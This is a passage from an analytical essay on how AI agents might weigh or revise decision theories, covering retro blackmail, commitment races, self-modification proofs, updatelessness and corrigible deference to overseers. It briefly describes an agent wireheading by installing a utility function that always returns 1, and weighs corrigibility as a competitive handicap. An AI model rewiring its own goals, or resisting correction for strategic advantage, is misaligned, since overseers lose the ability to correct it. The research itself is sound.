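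All of this assumes that $979,000 according to EDT and $1,000 according to CDT are on the same scale. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have struggled with a similar assumption, because different moral theories value different things. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. A decision theory takes the agent's values as given, so EDT and CDT can use the same utilities and differ only in the probabilities they multiply them by.

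A critic could reply that this unfairly favours EDT, since EDT counts everyone whose choices are correlated with the agent's and CDT does not. But correlations can also lower the stakes for EDT, although the authors expect this to be rare. In the paper's example, the agent takes boxes of money for a good charity, with $10,000 in box A and possibly $20,000 in box B. An evil twin always makes the same choice, with half the amounts, and gives the money to a cause that undoes the charity's work. The twin reduces the stakes for EDT from $9,600 to $4,800 and leaves them at $10,000 for CDT.

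A shared scale of utility isn't enough to combine every theory. Maximality, one of the theories for vague uncertainty, provides no measure of how much better one permitted option is than another, so an agent that gives it some credence needs a further rule for including its verdicts in the sum.

### Whether the largest stakes always win

A commenter on *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem* worried that weighing decision theories would expose an agent to Pascal's mugging. In this scenario, a stranger demands a small payment and promises an astronomical reward, so even a tiny chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. If one of the theories recommends paying, the enormous stakes under that theory could outweigh everything else. MacAskill answered that every attempt to weigh normative theories faces this problem, and that someone who solves it in ordinary decisions by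 using a bounded theory, which limits how much huge stakes can count, should apply a similar bound when weighing theories.

The Evidentialist's Wager describes an extreme version of this problem. If the universe contains infinitely many people whose choices are correlated with an altruistic agent's, then on one leading method of comparing infinite outcomes, any credence in EDT above zero is enough to make the agent act on EDT. That method can conflict with the principle that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. An altruist that is 99.9999% sure of CDT would still act on EDT, and further arguments for CDT could change its behaviour only by making it certain. Arguments could still change the agent's credences but would hardly affect its behaviour in these cases.

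A hostile arguer could exploit the same feature. Because the theories share the agent's utilities, the arguer can't introduce new values, but can invent a theory on which large outcomes depend on small acts. Suppose the theory implies that paying $1,000 secures $1 billion. The agent will then pay if its credence in the theory is above one in a million. The agent could protect itself by ignoring any theory in which it has less than 1% credence, but it would then also ignore EDT when its credence in EDT is 0.2%, and so lose the $979,000 gain.

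### Which theory governs the weighing

The agent can also be unsure whether to weigh the theories causally or evidentially. In another of MacAskill's cases, Sophie has 51% credence in EDT and 49% in CDT. Taking one box is worth 2 million lives according to both theories. Taking two is worth 1 million according to EDT and 3 million according to CDT. The causal version of the weighing uses her present credences, which make two-boxing worth 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 3, or 1.98 million, so it recommends one box. But Sophie regards the behaviour of typical people, herself included, as evidence about which theory is correct, and if she took both boxes, her credence in CDT would rise to 60%. The evidential version uses the credences she would have after each act, which make two-boxing worth 2.2 million and one-boxing still worth 2 million, so it recommends two boxes.

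To choose between the two versions, Sophie would need a third-order theory, and if she were unsure about that, a fourth-order one. MacAskill accepts this regress but doesn't consider it vicious. The two versions almost always agree, and in the rare cases where theories at every level conflict, he thinks there may be no fact about which act is most rational. MacAskill and colleagues add a rival, My Favourite Theory, under which the agent follows the decision theory it finds most credible. This rival often disagrees with both versions. They call the regress a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

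Philip Trammell, one of the philosophers they cite, argues that the regress can converge. If every theory assigns an act a value between those assigned at the level below, each new level narrows the range of values, and under certain conditions the range shrinks to a single number.

Trammell doesn't apply this to Newcomb's problem, but a calculation shows how it might work there. Suppose an agent has 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT. At every higher level, it has 80% credence in weighing by expected value and 20% in My Favourite Theory. The table shows how much each rule favours taking one box over taking two.

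| Level | Weighing by expected value | My Favourite Theory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $97,000 | −$1,000 |
| 3 | $77,400 | $97,000 |
| 4 | $81,320 | $77,400 |
| 5 | $80,536 | $81,320 |

At level 2, My Favourite Theory follows CDT. At each later level, it follows the verdict of the weighing rule one level down, because the agent finds that rule most credible. The figures approach about $80,700, so the agent takes one box. Trammell's general proof doesn't cover My Favourite Theory, which adopts one value outright instead of compromising, but the regress still settles in this case.

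An agent that is uncertain at every level about how to decide can also settle on a bad choice. In one of Trammell's examples, an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 0, while the alternative is certain to be worth 0.0001. At every level, the agent has 99% credence in maximising expected value and 1% in judging an act by its worst possible value. Each level lowers the value of the first act a little, and after enough levels the agent prefers the alternative. A theory that allows no trade-offs can thus determine the choice even when the agent has very low credence in it.

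The philosopher Brian Weatherson thinks there are only first-order norms, and no right or wrong way to respond to uncertainty about them. On this view, an agent should do whatever the correct decision theory recommends, whether or not it knows which theory that is. This avoids the regress, but it gives no guidance to an agent that is unsure which theory is correct, and it can't explain why someone who is 90% sure of CDT should leave an empty box A behind. Someone designing an agent for power can accept Weatherson's view and still ask which response to uncertainty works best.

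### What arguments still cannot change

The weighing rule determines which options are rational for the agent, so it is itself a decision theory. Arguments can change the credences it uses but not the rule. If the agent spreads its credence over several weighing rules, it still needs a procedure for combining them, such as repeating the calculation until the results converge, and that procedure is fixed.

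To change its credences in response to arguments, the agent also needs a standard for what makes an argument good. If it updates only on facts about the world, its credences may never change, because CDT and EDT can agree on all of those facts. It also cannot act on a theory to which it gives no credence, so an agent that has heard only of CDT and EDT needs some way to add LDT to the theories it considers. The agent can therefore change its credence in each theory while its method of weighing them stays fixed.

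### Whether the agent would accept the patch

No one seems to have applied this kind of weighing to retro blackmail, but Soares and Fallenstein's figures are enough to do so. Let q again be the agent's probability that the simulated agent declines the patch that would make it refuse to pay. According to CDT, declining the patch saves $50q million. According to LDT, accepting it saves $100 million, because the simulated agent would accept it too. With credence c in LDT and the rest in CDT, the agent accepts if

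100c > 50q(1 − c)

If the agent is sure that the simulated agent declines, q is 1 and c has to be above one third. That threshold is over 300 times the credence in EDT that the agent needed in Newcomb's problem, because the decision is now half as important under CDT as under LDT.

But q depends on what the agent expects an agent just like itself to do. If c is above one third, the agent accepts regardless of q, so it should expect the simulated agent to accept too. If c is lower, either expectation can be self-fulfilling. An agent that expects the simulated agent to decline will decline and lose $100 million. An agent that expects it to accept sets q at 0, which makes CDT indifferent, so even a tiny credence in LDT leads it to accept and lose nothing. This assumes that the agent's original code already contains the credence in LDT, or that the researcher can foresee the argument that will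 produce it.

The Adversarial Offer is harder for a weighing agent. EDT considers buying a box $0.25 worse than buying nothing, and CDT considers it at least $0.50 better, so even an agent with 60% credence in EDT buys one. The credence it would need in each case varies widely:

| Problem | Stakes for EDT or LDT | Stakes for CDT | Credence needed in EDT or LDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
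| Retro blackmail, q = 1 | $100 million | $50 million | 33% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy | 1 unit | 1 unit | 50% |
| Adversarial Offer | $0.25 | at least $0.50 | at least 67% |

The seller can also adjust the offer. A buyer with 80% credence in EDT may refuse when the boxes might hold $3, but if the seller raises the prize to $3.50, the expected loss under EDT falls to $0.125 and the expected gain under CDT rises to at least $0.75. The buyer then values the purchase at no less than 0.2 × $0.75 − 0.8 × $0.125, or $0.05, and buys. If the seller's predictions remain as accurate as before, she makes 12.5 cents on average. She can profit from a buyer with any credence in CDT by moving the prize closer to $4, but the smaller that credence is, the less she can make.

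## Rules for when an agent should revise its decision theory

An agent that weighs several decision theories needs a rule for which arguments may change its credences, and an agent that follows one theory at a time needs a rule for when to give that theory up. Either rule must specify what triggers a revision and which checks the revision must pass before the agent acts on it. If the aim is power, a good rule should handle retro blackmail, where a CDT agent refuses a free patch that would have saved it $100 million, and commitment races, where agents gain by binding themselves before their rivals do. It should also hold up against opponents who argue persuasively for a worse theory.

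### Making only the changes the present theory approves

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2007, follows the strictest version of the theory-bound agent's rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) explains that the machine may rewrite any part of its own code at any step, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Finding such a proof both triggers the rewrite and serves as the check on it.

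Everitt and colleagues asked whether an agent that could change itself in any way at any time would harm itself. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both what to do in the world and which policy to follow from the next step on. A policy specifies what the agent does after each possible history, so any change of decision theory that affected the agent's behaviour would count as a change of policy. In a second version, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy.

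An agent in this model can go wrong in two ways. It may judge the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it install a utility function that always returns 1. The future looks perfect when judged by that function, so the agent installs it and stops caring about chess. Or an agent may assume that it will keep following its original policy whatever it chooses now. Two actions that differ only in the next policy they select then look equally good to it, and it may pick a ruinous policy by accident.

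An agent avoids both mistakes if it foresees the effects of each change and judges them by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for such an agent is essentially non-modifying. An earlier proof had shown this only for at least one optimal policy. The agent can still make changes that leave its behaviour almost the same, such as speeding up its code.

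This seems to conflict with the case of the CDT agent that rewrites itself before someone copies it. The difference comes from the model's assumption that what the agent observes can depend on what it does in the world but not on how it has modified itself. Nobody in the model reads the agent's code, copies it or uses it to predict what the agent will do. The theorem therefore covers situations where the agent has nothing to gain from changing its decision theory. It doesn't apply to retro blackmail, where a Gödel machine that used CDT would find a proof that the patch lowers its expected utility, and would decline the patch.

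The theorem also assumes that the agent always chooses the best option. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, considered an agent whose decisions can each fall short of the best by up to ε. It gets between 0 and 1 units of utility per step, and it discounts the future by a factor γ per step, so it can expect at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the value it stands to lose from then on can be as large as

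min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can expect at most 10 units. Its worst-case loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 by step 45, and all 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. Losing 1 unit in 44 steps' time counts as a loss of less than 0.01 now, so the agent may carelessly accept a change that leads to it, and then lose the full unit when that step arrives.

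An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly mistaken beliefs or goals doesn't deteriorate like this, because it never makes a change that it considers harmful. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, its worst-case loss stays at 0.2. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst-case bounds, and that not every careless agent would do so badly. By analogy, a theory-bound CDT agent that optimised perfectly would keep paying retro blackmailers but get no worse, while one that was careless about small losses might drift into a worse decision theory without anyone arguing for it.

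A demand for proof creates a further difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in some formal system, and it is considering a more capable successor that will do the same. It can't foresee everything the successor will prove, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent system of the relevant kind can't supply this guarantee about itself. The system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove, so a system that could prove this for every statement could also prove false ones. An agent that insists on proof may therefore reject even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

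### Settling on a plan early

An agent could instead choose a plan for its whole future at the start, before it has learned or calculated much. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) discusses a problem in which this can help. Omega looks up a binary digit of π. If the digit is 1, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is 0, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been 1. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit considers both values equally likely, so a plan to pay is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950. An agent that already knows the digit is 1 gains nothing by paying.

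An updateless agent is supposed to choose its plan without using such knowledge. But it has to calculate to find the best plan, and it might work out the digit along the way. Garrabrant's solution was to limit the computation used to choose the plan. The agent treats the result of any calculation it can't finish within the limit as a future observation, and its plan specifies what to do for each possible result. The plan amounts to a single program that the agent will run once it has more computing power.

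Garrabrant then noticed that self-modification produces the same result. When an agent that expects to gain computing power rewrites itself, its limited early self chooses the program that its more powerful later self will run. He therefore equated the updateless version of a theory X with Son of X, at least in an environment where agents gain computing power over time.

The early self still needs a decision theory to choose the plan, and Garrabrant noted that his account leaves open which one. The choice matters in retro blackmail, where an early self that uses CDT pays, while one that uses EDT can accept the patch. Early planning therefore protects an agent from what it learns later, but not from a flaw in the theory it plans with.

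Dai, who had made a similar proposal in 2011, saw a dilemma in deciding how long the early self should think. If it thinks too little, it may choose a terrible plan because its estimates are poor. If it thinks too long, it may work out what its rivals will do and lose the bargaining advantage of having committed first. This could develop into an arms race, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent that doesn't think at all is certain to choose a bad plan and lose 40 units, and each round of thought halves the chance of choosing one. Each round also loses the agent an average of 1 unit in bargains if its rivals commit slowly, and 4 units if they commit fast.

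| Rounds of thought | Average loss from a bad plan | Total loss, slow rivals | Total loss, fast rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 21.25 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 6.63 | 24.63 |

The agent does best with five rounds of thinking against slow rivals, where it loses 6.25, and with three against fast ones, where it loses 17. Stopping sooner makes it a faster rival itself, which gives the others a reason to think less too.

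Garrabrant didn't claim to have solved this. He planned to leave the amount of early thought as an adjustable setting and to prove that an agent does well if the setting is high enough and the problems it faces lie far enough in the future.

If an agent learns everything and then uses all of it to decide which facts to ignore, its rivals can still influence it through what it learns, so it hasn't escaped the dilemma. Yudkowsky has objected that an updateless agent has no need to fear information, because learning something doesn't make it abandon its plan. This is true of an agent that already has a good plan for whatever it might learn, but a limited agent that has to plan early may not have one.

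### Revising commitments when a new possibility comes to mind

An early plan is especially likely to go wrong when something important never occurred to the agent. Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a rule for this case in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They distinguish being uncertain about a possibility from never having thought of it, and call the discovery of a new possibility "awareness growth". When its awareness grows, a closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its plan, while an open-minded one asks what probabilities it should have started with if it had known of the possibility all along. The open-minded agent then follows the plan that would have been best given those probabilities, as far as its past actions still allow.

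In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. She gets −10 if they crash, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if he swerves and she goes straight. She plans to go straight whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve. But he goes straight. It then occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are "crazy" and go straight regardless.

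If Alice updated on what she saw, she would swerve, because −1 is better than −10. If she were closed-minded, she would go straight and crash. An open-minded Alice works out the probability p that she should have assigned, before the game, to the other driver being crazy. Always going straight is worth −10p, since only a crazy driver would crash into her. Swerving whenever he goes straight is worth −1, since a normal driver would foresee it and go straight, as a crazy one would. So she swerves if p is above 10%. If p is 5%, she goes straight even though she can see him coming.

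A normal driver who knows that p is above 10% can exploit this by going straight, which makes Alice think of crazy drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues also define a second kind of open-minded agent, which keeps its old plan whenever revising the plan would let someone exploit the agent in this way. If p is 50%, this agent never swerves and averages −5 because it crashes into every crazy driver, while the exploitable agent always gets −1. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised probabilities and impossible to exploit, and they prefer the optimal one.

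That preference depends on how good the revised probabilities are. A commenter complained that Alice gave too much weight to crazy opponents, and that what matters is how common they actually are. If 2% of drivers are crazy but Alice settles on 50%, she loses 1 unit in every game, whereas she would lose only 0.2 on average by going straight.

Kokotajlo thought the rule would not end the commitment race, because agents would still rush to commit to strategies nobody had thought of, so that others would discover them, revise their priors and give way. A defender of the rule replied that it rewards rivals only for bringing up possibilities the agent would have wanted to consider from the start. Kokotajlo conceded that the rule probably made the problem somewhat less severe, since a rival gains nothing from a move the agent had already allowed for.

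Closing its mind to new arguments can also hurt an agent in bargaining. Suppose Alice has to accept or reject Bob's proposals for dividing $10, and she is so worried about conflict that she commits to accepting anything above $2. Bob offers her $2.01. She later learns of Yudkowsky's policy of accepting an unfair offer only with a probability low enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. If she accepted $2.01 only 62% of the time, Bob would average $4.95 from that offer, compared with $5 from a fair one. Alice could adopt this policy if she were still open to new arguments, but otherwise she would have to accept the $2.01.

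Under the rule as Macé and colleagues define it, an agent revises its probabilities but not its decision theory. A CDT agent could therefore follow the rule indefinitely and still refuse the patch in retro blackmail. A later proposal, "really open-minded updatelessness", would let the agent adopt any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, so an argument for LDT could count as a discovery. But "maximally wise" is hard to define in advance. For example, an AI that defined wisdom partly as having good prior probabilities would still be bound to that standard after it stopped believing in prior probabilities.

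Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to close its mind only if staying open took too much computation, if it expected to end up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or if other agents treated closed-minded agents better. Other agents might treat them better because a fixed policy is easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

### How much an updateless agent should learn

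Demski argues that an updateless agent needs to revise its starting point even when it has thought of nothing new. Suppose Omega replaces the digit of π with a single coin toss, then comes back every week with the same offer based on that toss. An updateless agent that lost the toss would keep paying $100 a week forever for the sake of a world in which it won.

Some readers may accept that, so Demski adds a harder case. An agent that has to learn about the world needs to start with a broad range of hypotheses, including strange ones. Suppose it initially assigns a 50% probability to being in a world of lizards, who will reward it lavishly if its policy is to refuse offers like Omega's everywhere else. An updateless agent on Earth will then keep refusing these offers, however much evidence it gets that it is on Earth. Dai replied that ordinary agents have the same problem, since one might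 avoid apples all its life in case a god rewards this after death. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower the probability an ordinary agent gives such a hypothesis, whereas for an updateless agent only the initial probability counts.

One remedy is for the agent to act on every fact, but only after a delay. Another is to treat the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. In Demski's example, the agent has $500 and Omega will visit five times. The agent picks the number of payments that maximises the product of its final wealth in the two worlds.

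| Times the agent pays | Wealth if it won the toss | Wealth if it lost | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

It pays twice and then stops. An agent that maximised its average wealth would pay all five times and have nothing left if it had lost the toss.

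*Geometric UDT* (2025), also by Demski, turns this into a more definite proposal. The agent divides its initial probabilities into hypotheses and works out what ordinary updating would achieve under each. It then chooses the policy that maximises the product of the gains over that baseline. This limits the influence of hypotheses with enormous stakes. If the lizards made all their rewards a thousand times larger, every product would grow by the same factor, and the agent's choice would stay the same. One drawback is that in a single encounter with Omega, the agent gains nothing from the deal in the world where it loses the toss, so it will pay only as part of some larger exchange.

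A commenter on Demski's essay thought no such rule could work in general, because an agent can't tell in advance which facts are safe to act on. Somebody could punish it for any revision, including a revision of what it thinks its starting beliefs should have been. Demski was willing to prove theorems that assume such cases don't arise, provided the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when they did.

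### Reconsidering only on set triggers

Under all these rules, the agent would still examine every argument it met. It could save effort by using an idea from research on planning. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions save effort by ruling out options in advance. Someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical no longer has to compare it with everything else they could do that weekend. Bratman and two computer scientists built this idea into a design for artificial agents. A filter removes any option that conflicts with the agent's plans, but an override lets some of these options through for proper deliberation. For example, if the traveller's favourite artist announces a concert near home that weekend, the override should let the traveller consider it, though they may still decide to go to New York.

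Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* examines what should trigger the override. The test has to take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything from scratch. It will therefore sometimes be wrong, because a test that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider an intention whenever some conflicting prospect is valuable enough in a respect the agent can assess with almost no effort.

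Cariani writes about intentions, but an agent could treat its decision theory as a standing plan and use the same method. To see what it might gain, suppose that thinking an argument through uses up 5 units of value, and that one argument in 100 is worth 200 units to the agent. If the agent examines every argument, it gains an average of 2 units from each and uses up 5, for a net loss of 3. Now suppose it first applies a test that uses up 0.1 units and lets through 80% of the valuable arguments and 5% of the others. The agent then examines fewer than 6% of the arguments, and for each argument it receives, it gains an average of 1.6 units and uses up about 0.4, for a net gain of about 1.2.

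The test also reduces the number of bad arguments the agent has to judge. If the agent has a 95% chance of rejecting each bad argument, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one out of 20. If only two of the 20 passed the test, that chance would fall to about 10%. But anything that is easy for the agent to assess may also be easy to fake. If the agent reconsiders its decision theory when someone promises a large gain, opponents will promise large gains. Past losses to predictors are harder to fake, but an agent that waits for them must lose at least once before it reconsiders.

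A trigger also determines only when the agent deliberates. Cariani assumes that the agent will deliberate by calculating expected value in some way. In retro blackmail, a CDT agent that does this calculation causally will reconsider the patch and decline it again.

A designer can also exempt some matters from every trigger for revision. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to stay firm on certain constraints even when an argument for crossing them is persuasive. That rule covers conduct and leaves the choice of decision theory open. But an agent could treat a few commitments the same way, such as refusing to pay blackmailers, while remaining free to discuss and even accept arguments about which decision theory is correct. Such a commitment would help in retro blackmail only if the agent's original code contained it.

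### Leaving the dispute to people

The LessWrong participant who thought decision theories were more like values than beliefs used the term "decision-theoretically corrigible" for AI systems that leave the choice of decision theory to their users. A corrigible system lets people correct it. This kind would avoid acting on a disputed theory while it helped people settle the dispute. People's considered judgment would then trigger any revision, which would also need their approval.

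The rule works best when the agent can wait. Nobody has to decide this year whether to cooperate with similar reasoners in parts of reality that we can't affect, and an agent that acted on a mistaken view of the question could make an irreversible mistake. Correction by people could also help with the drift that Tětek and colleagues describe. Their model doesn't include such correction, and they regard their results as a reason for more research on corrigibility.

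In retro blackmail, the agent can't safely wait. If it holds off on installing the patch while people debate, the researcher may foresee this and deploy the virus, leaving the agent a day to pay or refuse. CDT and LDT disagree about the patch, so declining it depends on a disputed theory as much as installing it does. If the agent asks its overseers, the researcher has to predict their answer. The agent is protected from the blackmail if they would predictably order it to install the patch, but not if they accept CDT.

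A corrigible agent is also at a disadvantage in a commitment race, because a binding commitment is the kind of irreversible act it avoids. If a rival has thrown out its steering wheel, the agent will probably swerve and get −1. But it won't end up in a crash caused by both agents committing. Its overseers could authorise some commitments in advance, but they would face Dai's dilemma about how long to think first.

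People can also fall for bad arguments. An opponent who can't persuade the agent can try to persuade its overseers, and the agent may influence them by how it explains the dispute. Deference also doesn't settle which standards to use. One writer imagines people asking two copies of an AI to resolve such questions. The copies propose to ask further copies of themselves, then to consult their developers' old opinions and idealise them, and finally realise that they don't know what "idealise" means. People therefore have to do some of the philosophy before they delegate the rest.

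### How the rules compare

| Rule | Retro blackmail | Commitment race | Persuasive bad argument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make only changes the present theory approves | A CDT agent declines the patch and pays | Commits early if its theory recommends it | Safe, unless the agent is careless about small losses |
| Settle on a plan early | Depends on the theory used to choose the plan | Commits fast, but may choose badly or collide with a rival | Safe once the plan is fixed, but can't correct mistakes in it |
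| Revise commitments when a new possibility comes to mind | Helps only if decision theories are open to revision and the researcher foresees the change | Rivals can exploit it with moves it hadn't considered | Exposed if the argument counts as a discovery |
| Reconsider only on set triggers | Depends on how the agent deliberates once triggered | Firm, unless a rival can set off a trigger | Screens out many, but opponents can imitate the trigger |
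| Leave the dispute to people | Depends on what the overseers would predictably decide | Slow to commit, so it usually gives way | Exposed through the overseers |

No rule does well in all three situations, but a designer can combine the rules because they apply to different parts of a revision. The agent can use a trigger to select which arguments to consider and an open-minded standard to evaluate them, and people can approve the result.

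Each added check makes the agent harder to mislead but also harder to correct, which can make blackmail profitable. Suppose someone presents the case for LDT to a CDT agent, and the argument has to pass two independent checks, each with a 70% chance of letting it through. The agent then has a 49% chance of adopting LDT and refusing to pay. A blackmailer who knows these odds but can't foresee the result, and who cares only about average profit, needs the chance of refusal to be below 40%, so he leaves the agent alone. A third check of the same kind would lower that chance to 34%. He would then deploy the virus, and the agent would lose about $117 million on average.

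If each check lets through 20% of bad arguments, the third check also reduces the share that succeed from 4% to 0.8%. For an agent that expects to face one blackmailer and one bad argument, that reduction would be worth the extra risk of blackmail only if a successful bad argument cost more than about $3.7 billion.
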